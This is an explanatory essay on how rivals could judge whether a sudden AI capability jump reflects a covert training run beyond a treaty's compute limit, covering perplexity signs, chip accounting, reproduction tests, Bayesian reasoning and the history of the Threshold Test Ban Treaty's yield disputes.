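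Ivanov used text newer than any of the models and corrected for differences in how they split it into tokens. He got much the same result with code as with web pages, which partly answers a complaint that OpenAI's use of code favours recent models. He is less sure that the result applies to the leading closed models.

### A larger run or a better method

Each explanation for a capability jump should leave a different combination of signs. The table shows the usual pattern for each, as changes from the developer's previous model.

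| Explanation | Base-model perplexity | Rare facts | Speed and price | Subjects that improve | Lead at a fixed budget | Traces of another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert run (pretraining) | Lower | More, if the model is bigger | Slower and dearer, if the model is bigger | Nearly all | Remains | None |
| Better algorithms | Lower | Slightly more | Same or cheaper | Nearly all | Remains | None |
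| Better data | Lower | Depends on the text | Same | Those the data cover | Remains | Some, if the data are synthetic |
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning | Same | Slightly more | Same per token, but longer answers | Mostly checkable ones | Shrinks at small budgets | None |
| Distillation | Lower or same | Limited by the student's size | Often cheaper | The teacher's strengths | Remains | Likely |
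| More inference compute | Same | Same | Same per token, but more tokens | Mostly checkable ones | Disappears | None |
| Scaffolding | Same | Same, unless it adds search | Varies by task | Those that need tools or memory | Disappears in the old scaffold | None |
| Better elicitation | Same | Same | Same | Varies | Disappears if the old model gets the same help | None |

The signs are fairly useful for telling improvements in pretraining from later ones, but poor for telling a covert run from better algorithms, which is the distinction a compute limit depends on. Suppose a country has a model with 50 billion active parameters. Training it on 3 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the draft treaty's ceiling, while 30 trillion tokens would take nine times the ceiling. The two models would be the same size, run at the same speed and cost the same to serve. The second would have a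 lower perplexity, but so would a model trained on 3 trillion tokens with a sufficiently better method.

OpenAI's recent progress is an example of the problem. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that log-perplexity across OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong contributor gw thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then released two years of accumulated research together and quickly enlarged its runs. On that account, algorithmic efficiency and training compute rose together. Anthropic's loss also fell, but McCandlish credited many of the company's recent gains to better algorithms. Raschka wants to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training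 FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would show how much of the fall came from compute, but OpenAI hasn't published those numbers.

Perplexity doesn't even give a reliable figure for effective compute, the product of A and C. If model and dataset grow together in the best proportion, the scaling law simplifies to

L = E + k / C_eff^γ

where k is a constant and γ is about 0.15 in the best-known published fit. The floor, E, is unknown for OpenAI's test. If it is 0.3, the drop from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 corresponds to about 7 times as much effective compute. A floor of 0.5 makes it about 21 times, and a floor of 0.7 about 4,200 times. An observer could therefore read the same two measurements as a modest advance or an enormous one.

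A large pretraining gain also does not always produce a visible capability jump. Radar Digital notes that the indices of overall ability did not speed up nearly as much as OpenAI's perplexity fell. METR tried to explain this gap with its suggestion about output tokens. If a pretraining gain can take months to appear in test scores, a country could complete a covert run without a sudden jump to alert its rivals.

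### Developers who expect the tests

A developer that knows which signs its rivals look for can change many of them. It can train a model to decline questions about rare facts, rewrite a teacher's answers before using them, or serve a small model slowly and at a high price. Perplexity is especially easy to raise. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity is infinite because it gives some correct tokens zero probability.

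Honestly lowering perplexity is much harder than raising it, as long as the test text stays secret, so a low figure is good evidence of a real gain in pretraining. A high figure is only weak evidence against one, which helps a country that wants its model to look as if it took less compute than it did. Speed is somewhat harder to fake for this purpose, because making a large model look small means serving it quickly, which takes more or faster chips. Selling it cheaply as well may mean losing money on every answer.

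The simplest way to avoid these tests is not to release the model. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes a loss curve published by Anthropic that included three internal models, from August, September and November 2026, that the public could not use. The November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model, and outsiders learned of it because Anthropic chose to include it in the chart.

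A rival might still see what an unreleased model has produced, such as a mathematical proof or the traces of a cyberattack. That could reveal a surprising ability, but the rival couldn't ask the model about obscure facts, time its answers or run it again on a fixed budget. It also wouldn't know whether the model had succeeded on its first attempt or its ten-thousandth.

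## Checking the compute and the claimed method

A model's behaviour rarely shows whether its developer used more compute or used it better, so an investigator may have to examine the computers. The suspicious observer's third premise is that lawful compute could not have produced the jump. An investigator can test this by adding up how a country's chips were used and checking whether enough compute is unaccounted for to allow a covert run. The investigator can also test whether the method the developer credits produces the same gain within the legal compute limit.

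### Compute accounting

The most that a group of chips can have done is

available compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. At 40 percent utilisation, 10,000 H100-equivalents running for 100 days perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 35 times the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24. Compute accounting compares this total with the uses the owner declares. If the declared uses explain nearly all of it, little compute is left for a covert run.

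*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, divides verification into four checks. Inspectors must confirm that the chips' owner described its declared work truthfully, that this work obeyed the rules, that the declared work accounts for everything the known chips did, and that no large stock of chips is missing from the declaration. A government that wants to cheat will try to evade the weakest check.

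The chips and the days are fairly easy to count, but utilisation is not. Baker and colleagues put its range at below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the work, the hardware and the quality of the engineering. One of their proposals is to assume that the owner ran its chips efficiently. Inspectors then calculate how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours explained = declared FLOP / (peak FLOP per hour × best plausible utilisation)

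Suppose the owner of those 10,000 chips declares that they spent the 100 days, or 24 million chip-hours, on 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP of training. If inspectors think a good developer could have reached 50 percent utilisation, they would expect the work to have taken only 19.2 million chip-hours. The other 4.8 million could have supplied a further 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than eight times the ceiling. But the owner may just have had slow networks or poor engineers. DeepSeek's V3 run reached only about 23 percent utilisation, so this test would have left more than half of its chip-hours unexplained.

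Inspectors could also estimate the number of operations from the chips' electricity use, but the energy per operation varies with the type of calculation, the temperature and the amount of data moved. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so they may perform more operations than the six-times formula implies. Baker and colleagues' third option is to compare the pattern of power use and data traffic over time with what the declared work should produce. They regard all three options as unfinished research and think such methods suit agreements that can tolerate a small undeclared share.

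The lower the compute limit, the more accurate the accounting must be. A country with a million H100-equivalents at 40 percent utilisation can do about 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. A run at the draft treaty's limit would use 0.03 percent of that, so accounting could rule out a breach only if its total error were smaller than 0.03 percent. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP, an error of almost 3 percent would be acceptable.

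### Inspectors, sensors and witnesses

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. A developer can spread one training run over several sites, but only a few companies make advanced chips. Inspectors would count the chips at each declared site, then use cameras and further visits to check that none leaves. Baker and colleagues also propose following a random sample of chips from the factory until they are destroyed.

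Comparing two sets of records can reveal missing chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling to China, cites reporting that Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. An inspector could ask where the other 50,000 or so are, though the gap doesn't prove that they went to China.

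Knowing where the chips are doesn't show what they did. To check that, inspectors can re-run part of the declared work. A developer regularly saves copies of a model's parameters during training. The inspector picks two consecutive copies at random, starts from the earlier one, runs the declared code on the declared data, and checks that the result is close to the later one. If a fraction f of these stretches is false and the inspector re-runs n of them, the chance of finding at least one false stretch is

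1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1 percent of the stretches are false, 300 tests give a 95 percent chance of finding one. If 0.03 percent are false, inspectors would need about 10,000 tests for the same chance. These figures assume that a false stretch always fails, but Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might fabricate records that pass a simple test. Re-running also can't detect work on chips that nobody declared.

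The re-running has to happen on computers that both sides trust. In Baker and colleagues' design, the inspecting side supplies and secures the chips that process the developer's code and data. The inspected side controls what leaves the building, which is little more than a verdict.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a way to preserve evidence before anyone makes an accusation. Devices on the cables into and out of a data centre compute a hash of all the data that passes, which is a short code that changes if the data change but doesn't reveal what they were. The inspectors keep the hashes and the owner keeps the data. If a surprising model appears a year later, inspectors can demand a random sample of the old data and check it against the hashes, so the owner can't make up a false record of what passed through the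 data centre.

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft for MIRI, Cankaya warns that a failed check doesn't show what caused it. A cosmic ray may have flipped a bit, or the checking software may have misjudged an unusual case. False alarms will destroy the agreement if inspectors treat every fault as cheating, but a cheat can blame a malfunction if they excuse every fault. Cankaya wants the parties to learn the typical false alarms through testing and to agree beforehand on how an investigation will move from one level of disclosure to the next.

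A cruder method is to limit how fast data can move between groups of chips. The chips in a large training run constantly exchange updates to the model, while chips serving customers send out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow link to everything else. Reinforcement learning makes the distinction less reliable, because the chips running it spend most of their time generating answers.

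People working on a covert run may also reveal it. Baker and colleagues count 287 contributors listed in OpenAI's paper on GPT-4, 529 in Meta's on Llama 3, and 1,254 in Google's on Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94 percent. With 30 people, it would be 26 percent. A government running a covert project would choose loyal people and watch them closely, so the real chances could be much lower. Such a project also needs fewer people as AI takes over more of the research.

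The methods differ greatly in how soon inspectors could use them.

| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and visiting declared sites | Could start at once, given access | Misses chips that the owner hid before the count |
| Tracking new chips from the factory | Needs little new technology, but takes time to set up | Doesn't cover older chips |
| Measuring power and other physical signs | Research | Large errors in estimating operations |
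| Re-running samples of declared work | Research; also needs computers that both sides trust | Can't detect undeclared chips |
| Recording or limiting data traffic | Prototypes | Unproven against a determined government |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Could start soon | A small, loyal team may keep the secret |

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports that two groups, Ulyssean in 2025 and Amodo in 2026, built prototype devices that record traffic, and that Amodo also built one that limits it. The paper also reports experiments in which limits on data traffic separated training from ordinary use.

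The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) is fairly optimistic, and lists the amount of compute and its division between training and inference among the facts that inspectors can check now or soon. Baker and colleagues consider a harder case, a government determined to hide a violation, and expect that it could evade the technical methods until research has advanced a good deal. Scher and Thiergart agree that most of the methods need years of work, but argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology. If an agreement started tomorrow, for example, inspectors would count chips and talk to staff.

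### How much hardware might stay hidden

Even a complete account of the known chips can't rule out a training run on unknown ones. About 290 H100s could reach the draft treaty's compute ceiling in 100 days, so chip tracking would have to be nearly complete to rule out a hidden run of that size.

A member of MIRI's governance team has guessed that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring under the draft treaty, but stresses that nobody knows. The guess assumes that governments fear advanced AI enough to accept intrusive checks, and that inspectors find the vast majority of existing chips and track effectively all new ones. The unmonitored stock would be chips hidden before the agreement or other pooled hardware, such as gaming chips, and it should shrink as chips wear out. Running for 100 days at 40 percent utilisation, it could perform between 35 and 1,700 times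 as much computation as the treaty's ceiling.

The other published estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its scenario *AI 2040* recommends an arms control deal between the United States and China, called Plan A. The group estimates that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent (an 80 percent interval) of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that China starts a year before the deal and works competently, and that the United States carries out the plan competently.

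The two estimates are closer than they look. Epoch AI's figures imply a world stock of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and 0.1 to 1.4 percent of that is roughly 22,000 to 310,000. But the stock is growing fast, and in the scenario it reaches about 200 million at the start of 2029, when the same percentages would give 200,000 to 2.8 million.

Both estimates are judgements about an inspection system that doesn't exist. The best real evidence on how well governments track chips comes from American export controls, and it is discouraging. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 percent of the world stock, more than twice the top of Plan A's range.

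The comparison is somewhat unfair to a treaty, because China had not agreed to the export controls, selling the chips inside China was legal, and no international inspectors were counting them. Epoch AI also had to guess what share of smuggling authorities and journalists detect, with a 90 percent interval of 10 to 80 percent. Still, if a treaty's inspectors missed only one chip for every hundred that smugglers moved, running those 6,600 missing chips for 100 days could exceed the draft treaty's ceiling more than twentyfold.

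A hidden stock of chips matters less under Plan A because declared projects could keep growing. In one branch of the scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while around 100 million are used openly for AI research. Under the draft treaty, even 10,000 hidden chips could train a far larger model than any lawful project could. Chip accounting can therefore make a covert run less likely and show that the known data centres did not host one, but it can't rule out a run elsewhere in the country when the limit is as low as 10^24 FLOP.

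### Reproducing the gain

An accused country could instead try to prove its innocence by disclosing its method to a body that both sides trust. That body would then try to reproduce the capability gain without exceeding the compute limit.

The claimed method is easiest to check if the developer credits better scaffolding or more inference compute, because the investigators can run the old model with the new software and compare the scores. If the developer credits better training, the investigators have to train a model themselves, and they would need the code, the data and an agreed test with a pass mark set in advance. They should start from random parameters, since the developer's own starting model could contain the results of a secret run. They also have to find out where the data came from, in case a hidden, larger model generated some of it.

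A low limit makes this kind of proof cheap. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 H100-hours at 40 percent utilisation. At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for its chips, it would cost about $1.4 million, so investigators could afford to repeat the whole run several times. Reproducing a run the size of Grok 4's would cost about $700 million and occupy a very large data centre for months. Accounting cannot enforce a ceiling as low as the draft treaty's with confidence, but investigators can test an explanation by repeating a run of that size in full.

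A successful reproduction shows that the method could have produced the jump lawfully, but not that the developer used it. A country might have trained its model in a covert run and found the efficient method afterwards, or used secret experiments to find it. With hashes recorded during the original run, investigators could check that the declared code and data existed then, and could re-run parts of the original training. Before the jump, someone would have had to install the devices that record these hashes.

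A failed test is harder to interpret, because an innocent country could still fail its first one. Training involves chance, and the developer may have kept the best of many attempts. The investigators may also lack practical knowledge that the developer's staff never wrote down.

### Why a small test can mislead

Investigators may want to test the method at small scale to save time. They would also need an exemption from the draft treaty's research rules to test a new method above 10^22 FLOP.

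A small test can wrongly discredit an honest developer, because some methods help more in larger runs. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, for example, grew with the size of the run. Suppose a new method doubles efficiency at 10^21 FLOP and its advantage grows by half with every tenfold increase in compute. The gain would be 3× at 10^22, 4.5× at 10^23 and about 6.8× at 10^24. Investigators who tested the method only at 10^21 FLOP would find a twofold gain and conclude that it could not explain a nearly sevenfold gain at 10^24.

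A small test can also wrongly clear a developer that did carry out a secret large training run. Strict filtering of training text helps small models more than large ones, so a method based on it might cut the compute needed by a factor of five in the test but by almost nothing in the run that investigators are trying to explain. Testing at several sizes would show whether the gain grows or shrinks with scale. Extending that trend to a run 100 or 1,000 times larger would still be risky, and the smaller tests would miss a gain that appeared only near full size.

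The same member of MIRI's team discusses a more ambitious test, a closely supervised "shadow" project. International authorities would run their own AI project with only as many chips as they thought a covert project might have, to learn what such a project could achieve. A shadow project with a lawful amount of compute could instead test an innocent explanation. If it independently made a similar jump, the third premise would be false, and the accused country would not have had to disclose anything.

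If the shadow project made no such jump, that would prove little, since its researchers might have missed the idea. The project would also create the kind of system the agreement was meant to prevent. The MIRI researcher is undecided, comparing the project to the mock attacks that security teams use to find weaknesses, but also to good people chasing a ghost off a cliff.

### What proof costs

A country that proves its innocence by disclosing its method may give away the advantage that made its rival suspicious. Methods are also much easier to steal than models. Suppose a secure test facility leaks 1,000 bits a second. At that rate, a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter would take about 250 years to leak, while a 10-kilobyte description of a new training method would take 80 seconds.

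*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this kind of conflict is the main obstacle to arms control in general. An agreement must provide enough transparency to make cheating risky, without revealing so much about the inspected state's weaknesses that it is no longer secure. For some weapons, no level of inspection meets both requirements.

Their model gives the first requirement an exact form. Suppose one state might arm in secret and the other watches with spies and satellites. An agreement without inspections can hold only if

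δ × [λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × G − k

S is the value the agreement saves by avoiding an arms race or war. Some or all of it can go to the first state as a reward for complying. In each period, λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the other side detects it if it hasn't yet succeeded. G is what the cheat gains by succeeding instead of being caught and punished, k is the cost of trying, and δ is the weight states put on the next period. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, since the state loses its reward if it is caught or if its success becomes known. The right side is the expected profit.

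Suppose S is 10, λ is 0.1, k is 1 and δ is close to 1. If G is 50, the agreement holds when the chance of detection is at least a third. If G is 100, the chance has to be at least about 89 percent. The more decisive a secret lead in AI would be, the better the monitoring has to be. Inspections can raise τ, but what they reveal may also help the inspecting state in a later conflict.

Iraq, as Coe and Vaynman describe it, is the closest case to a falsely accused country. After the Gulf War, it obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections. They argue that it did this because it expected the United States to use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. The inspections therefore never reassured other governments, which contributed to the 2003 war. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation,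 as nuclear non-proliferation does. But an innocent AI developer with a valuable new method would have a strong reason to refuse.

In the cases that Coe and Vaynman studied, states mostly agreed to limit what they could watch from outside. Between the world wars, the most successful agreement covered only large warships, which spies could count. Outsiders can also observe large data centres, but not training methods. In a later book, however, Vaynman argues that states which expect each other to cheat sometimes risk an agreement with intensive verification when domestic politics, such as a change of leader, makes a rival's future behaviour uncertain.

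### Separating the proof from the secret

Daley thinks designers should try to make the compliance signal separable from the secret, a property he calls filterability. He thinks the inspected country should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, rather than rely on their promise to ignore what they don't need. He considers it unproven that this can work against a hostile government.

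Even a narrow report can reveal more than its authors intend. Daley gives the example of compliance statements that are each harmless alone but together show how often a laboratory runs its experiments. A rival can also store the statements and analyse them years later with better AI. Countries fear this and share less, which leaves more doubt about compliance, so their rivals demand more access. Better analysis can therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

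Developers can protect their secrets more easily when accounting for compute than when proving that a method works. A statement that no run exceeded 10^24 FLOP need not reveal how any model works, but a test of the method has to use the method. A trusted facility could still keep the details inside and release only whether the gain appeared within the compute limit. Even a positive result would help a rival, which would learn that a large improvement was possible and could direct its researchers to look for it.

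Plan A would instead remove most of the secrets. A METR researcher describes the plan's proposal for "total research transparency" on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Roughly, everyone could see anything that any AI researcher can see, and run any experiment that any AI researcher can run. That would include training code, model designs and measurements of how performance grows with compute. Model weights and customers' data would stay protected.

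Under such a rule, a better training method would rarely surprise a rival, because the rival's researchers would have watched it develop and could already have tested it. No one would have to decide in advance which facts an investigation needed, either. The METR researcher contrasts this with METR's recent work on a report about the risks of frontier AI. METR had to justify each question to the AI companies, whose lawyers and press staff reviewed the answers. For months, only a few people at METR could see all the information. An investigator under those conditions might never think to ask about the change that caused a jump.

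Companies would lose most of the value of their research, and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. The METR researcher expects governments will probably have to settle for third-party audits, which provide less openness and less certainty.

Transparency would also help anyone with hidden chips, because a covert project could copy the best public methods and get more from every chip. This is one reason Plan A's designers want progress to come mainly from adding monitored compute instead of from better algorithms. The rule could also expose only the research of laboratories that governments know about. If a country's new model came from a secret laboratory, its rivals could read all of the country's published research and still not find the cause of the capability gain.

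## What a capability jump justifies: suspicion, inspection or a new limit

Inspections take time and may never be conclusive, so a government that sees a rival's model improve suddenly has to respond while it is still unsure whether the rival broke the compute limit. It can wait, ask questions, demand an inspection or declare a breach. The choice depends on how likely a breach is given the jump, and on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If the gain turns out to be lawful, the government still has to ask whether the limit is achieving its purpose.

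### How far a jump moves the odds

Bayes' rule describes how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. It is simplest in terms of odds, which divide the chance that something is true by the chance that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if there was a breach, divided by the chance of seeing it if there wasn't.

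These numbers are illustrative, because the agreement doesn't exist and so there is no data on breaches. Suppose a government thinks there is a 2 percent chance that its rival broke the limit this year. It expects a rival that broke the limit to show a capability jump 50 percent of the time, and one that complied to show a jump 20 percent of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 2.5. A jump raises the odds of a breach from about 0.020 (2 to 98) to 0.051, which is a probability of about 5 percent.

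Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 such years, 20 contain a breach. Jumps occur in 10 of those 20 years and in 196 of the 980 lawful years, so only 10 of the 206 jumps come from a breach.

The jump is weak evidence because lawful jumps are common. If a fifth of compliant countries show one, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 5 even if every breach produces a jump, so in this example the probability of a breach can't rise from 2 percent to more than about 9. A bigger jump can be stronger evidence. Better methods might well produce a threefold gain in effective compute in a year, but would rarely produce a thousandfold gain in six months. The absence of a jump is also weak evidence, since a country that cheats can keep its model secret. A year without a jump lowers the probability only from 2 percent to about 1.3.

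Now suppose the government learns that a large shipment of chips never reached the data centre that ordered it. It judges such a loss ten times as likely after a breach as without one. If the missing chips are independent evidence, the odds of a breach rise to 0.51 and the probability to about 34 percent.

Two signs are independent here if, whether the observer assumes a breach or compliance, one sign doesn't make the other more likely. Two newspapers may both report the missing chips after talking to the same customs officer. An observer who counted the reports separately would multiply the odds by ten twice and arrive at 84 percent, even though the second report added almost nothing. The same mistake is easy to make with test scores. A better pretraining method can raise a model's scores on twenty benchmarks and lower its perplexity, but all of those changes are evidence of a single improvement,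 which might be lawful.

The starting probability also matters. A government that began at 20 percent instead of 2 would reach 38 percent after the jump and 86 percent after learning of the missing chips. Two governments could therefore agree on all the evidence, reason correctly and still disagree about whether their rival had probably cheated.

### What an explanation is worth

The accused country will probably say that it found a better algorithm. That statement is evidence of innocence only if an honest country would be more likely than a cheat to make it. If 90 percent of honest countries and 90 percent of cheats would say this, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 34 percent.

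The Soviet Union offered an explanation of this kind after an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979. Reagan (1987) told Congress in the report *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements* that Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but that the United States had evidence of an accident at a banned biological weapons facility. The Soviet explanation was plausible, because people do catch anthrax from infected meat, but it was false. In 1992 Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had caused the outbreak.

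An innocent explanation becomes useful once someone checks it. Suppose investigators try to reproduce the gain within the compute limit, and expect 80 percent of honest countries and 20 percent of cheating ones to pass, since a few cheats will also have a better method. A pass is then a quarter as likely after a breach as without one, so it lowers the probability of a breach from about 33 percent to about 11 percent.

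| Evidence added | Likelihood ratio | Odds of a breach | Probability of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.020 | 2% |
| A capability jump | 2.5 | 0.051 | 5% |
| Missing chips | 10 | 0.51 | 34% |
| An unchecked explanation | 1 | 0.51 | 34% |
| A successful reproduction | 0.25 | 0.13 | 11% |

The country is still under more suspicion than it was before the jump, because the test did nothing to explain the missing chips.

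### The cost of each mistake

Let p be the probability of a breach, M the cost of failing to respond to a real one, and F the cost of responding to one that never happened. A response is worth making if

p × M > (1 − p) × F

which is the same as

p > F / (F + M)

Suppose a missed breach does 100 units of harm. If asking an innocent rival for records does 3 units of harm, asking is worthwhile when the probability of a breach is above about 3 percent. An inspection, at 10 units, is worthwhile above about 9 percent, and leaving the agreement, at 300 units, only above 75 percent. On these figures, the jump alone justifies asking for records, and the jump and the missing chips together justify an inspection but not leaving the agreement.

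After a false alarm, an innocent country may have to reveal a valuable method to clear itself, and the accusation can end an agreement that was working. A missed breach could give the cheating country a lasting lead, and other countries might conclude that they can cheat too.

The formula assumes that a response prevents all the harm of a breach, but a capability jump usually comes too late for that. Daley warns that if a regime detects a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, it "provides information, not a warning". An investigation may still stop the next run. A weaker sign during training, such as an unexplained rise in a data centre's power use, could be more useful than a dramatic jump afterwards.

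Governments also have to decide for themselves how much uncertainty to accept. In early 1963, Daley recounts, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers reflected political judgements about that, and neither came from seismologists. The two sides failed to agree, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

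### The Threshold Test Ban Treaty

Eleven years later, in July 1974, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. It banned underground weapon tests with a yield, or explosive energy, above 150 kilotons of TNT, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Neither country ratified the treaty until 1990, but *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, records that each announced in 1976 that it would keep to the limit. After the signing, the two countries spent more than a decade disputing an inference much like the one from capability to compute.

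The 150-kiloton limit came from politics as much as from science. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) says that the head of the American arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons and that Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. His secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, raised the figure to 150 when he learned that the secretary of defense would accept nothing lower. Foreign seismic stations could have monitored compliance with any of the three limits.

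American seismologists could not measure a Soviet yield directly. They measured the strength of the seismic waves that reached distant stations and converted it with a formula of this kind:

magnitude = a + b × log(yield) + site correction

They had worked out a and b mainly from American tests in Nevada, where the deep rock is unusually hot and absorbs much of a wave's energy. The rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan is cold and transmits waves well, so an explosion there looks bigger from a distance than an equal one in Nevada. This made the site correction necessary. Evernden and Marsh (1987), a geophysicist and a defence analyst, likewise trace the difference between the sites to the Earth's crust and upper mantle.

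American officials knew about this effect before they signed the treaty. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion called Longshot on an Alaskan island. The Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons, almost four times the true figure.

When American monitors began reporting Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons in 1976, the US government protested privately and Moscow rejected the charge. In 1977 a scientific panel advising the monitors agreed unanimously that they needed a site correction. But it recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested, so that the monitors would be unlikely to underestimate a Soviet test and miss a breach. This made false alarms more likely. If the Nevada formula exaggerated Soviet yields as badly as it had exaggerated Longshot's, correcting half the error in magnitude would still leave yields overstated by a factor of about 1.9,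 and a lawful 150-kiloton test would look like a 290-kiloton one.

Van der Vink and Paine write that the American government's failure to adopt the right correction led it to repeatedly accuse the Soviet Union of "likely" violations from 1981 to 1990. They also accuse the Reagan and Bush administrations of using doubts about verification to delay a complete test ban. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, instead describes the 1977 correction as the Carter administration's way of avoiding a confrontation, since tests that had looked like 300 kilotons now appeared to comply.

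That objection deserved an answer, because a correction that turns apparent violations into lawful tests is convenient for anyone who wants to keep a treaty, just as "better algorithms" can explain away almost any capability jump. The seismologists Lynn Sykes and Ines Cifuentes tested the correction by estimating yields from surface waves, which travel along the outside of the Earth, and using the results to recalibrate the estimates from waves that pass through its interior. The University of Alaska Geophysical Institute's *nuclear test detection* reports their finding that the seven largest Soviet explosions from 1976 to 1982 were nearly identical in size, at close to 150 kilotons. People who alleged cheating had put them at 260 to 800 kilotons.

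The official position changed slowly. In February 1987 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, told the Senate that Soviet testing was consistent with the limit. That same month Reagan signed *National Security Decision Directive 260*, reproduced by the US State Department. In it he acknowledged that the government was still reviewing its methods for estimating yields, but he kept the earlier finding of a likely violation during the review. In his report to Congress that December, he said that a test since February had raised new concern, and he put off any revision until the following spring.

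The administration had some reason to be highly suspicious from the start. Its reports listed Soviet violations of several other agreements, including the biological weapons ban, and it was right about that one. A history of cheating should raise the starting probability of a breach, but it gave no information about how strongly the rock under Kazakhstan transmitted seismic waves.

### Errors near the limit

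Even with the right correction, an estimate could be wrong by chance. Officials described the method as accurate to a factor of two, which meant that 95 percent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might have been 300.

van der Vink and Paine reply that a country planning to cheat couldn't count on such luck. A 300-kiloton test had about one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or less, and an equal chance of measuring 600 or more. If the errors were independent, three such tests would have one chance in 64,000 of all appearing lawful.

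A country that tests right at the limit will also often appear to exceed it, since about half its measurements will come out too high. Depending on the method, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above the 150-kiloton limit. The same methods gave estimates above the limit for about as many American tests. A few high readings were therefore very weak evidence of cheating. The treaty's negotiators had expected some overshooting. FAS quotes an understanding that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations. A compute limit could include a similar allowance, since a developer may have to restart a run or miscount its operations.

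Combining independent methods reduces random error. If each of n methods is accurate to a factor of K, their average is accurate to a factor of

F = K^(1/√n)

Averaging three methods that are each accurate to a factor of two gives an estimate accurate to a factor of about 1.5. But averaging doesn't remove an error that all the methods share. An observer who estimates compute from twenty benchmarks instead of one will get a steadier estimate, but it will still be ten times too high if the developer has become ten times as efficient.

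### The Joint Verification Experiment

The treaty's original protocol included a plan to solve the problem of the site correction. Each side had to reveal the yields of two past or new tests in each distinct testing area, so that the other could compare them with its seismic records. But the exchange was to take place only after ratification, and senators hesitated to approve the treaty because they doubted that the United States could measure Soviet yields. Their hesitation delayed the data that would have improved American measurements, and the countries didn't exchange it until June 1988.

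In August and September 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union went further with the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The American method, called CORRTEX, used an electrical cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the speed at which the cable shortened indicated the yield. Each side could then compare a measurement taken near the explosion with the seismic signal, and so directly check the conversion from seismic signal to yield for the other's site.

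The first explosion, in Nevada, embarrassed the Americans. The Washington Post reported that CORRTEX had measured it at about 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS pointed out that distant Soviet seismic stations, using the kind of method American officials had called unreliable, had measured it at 140. The American government said the test had complied, and it may well have, because the reading exceeded the limit by less than CORRTEX's stated 30 percent margin of error.

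*Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion* (Priestley, Walter and colleagues, 1990) estimates that the explosion in Kazakhstan had a yield of 118 kilotons, based on a type of wave that travels through the crust, recorded at four stations within 750 kilometres. The American government refused to publish the official yield, so outsiders had to test the seismic methods on other explosions. A Soviet journal had published the yields of many past explosions, and a Norwegian station had recorded the same kind of crustal wave from four of the more recent ones. All four measurements agreed with the published yields to within 30 percent.

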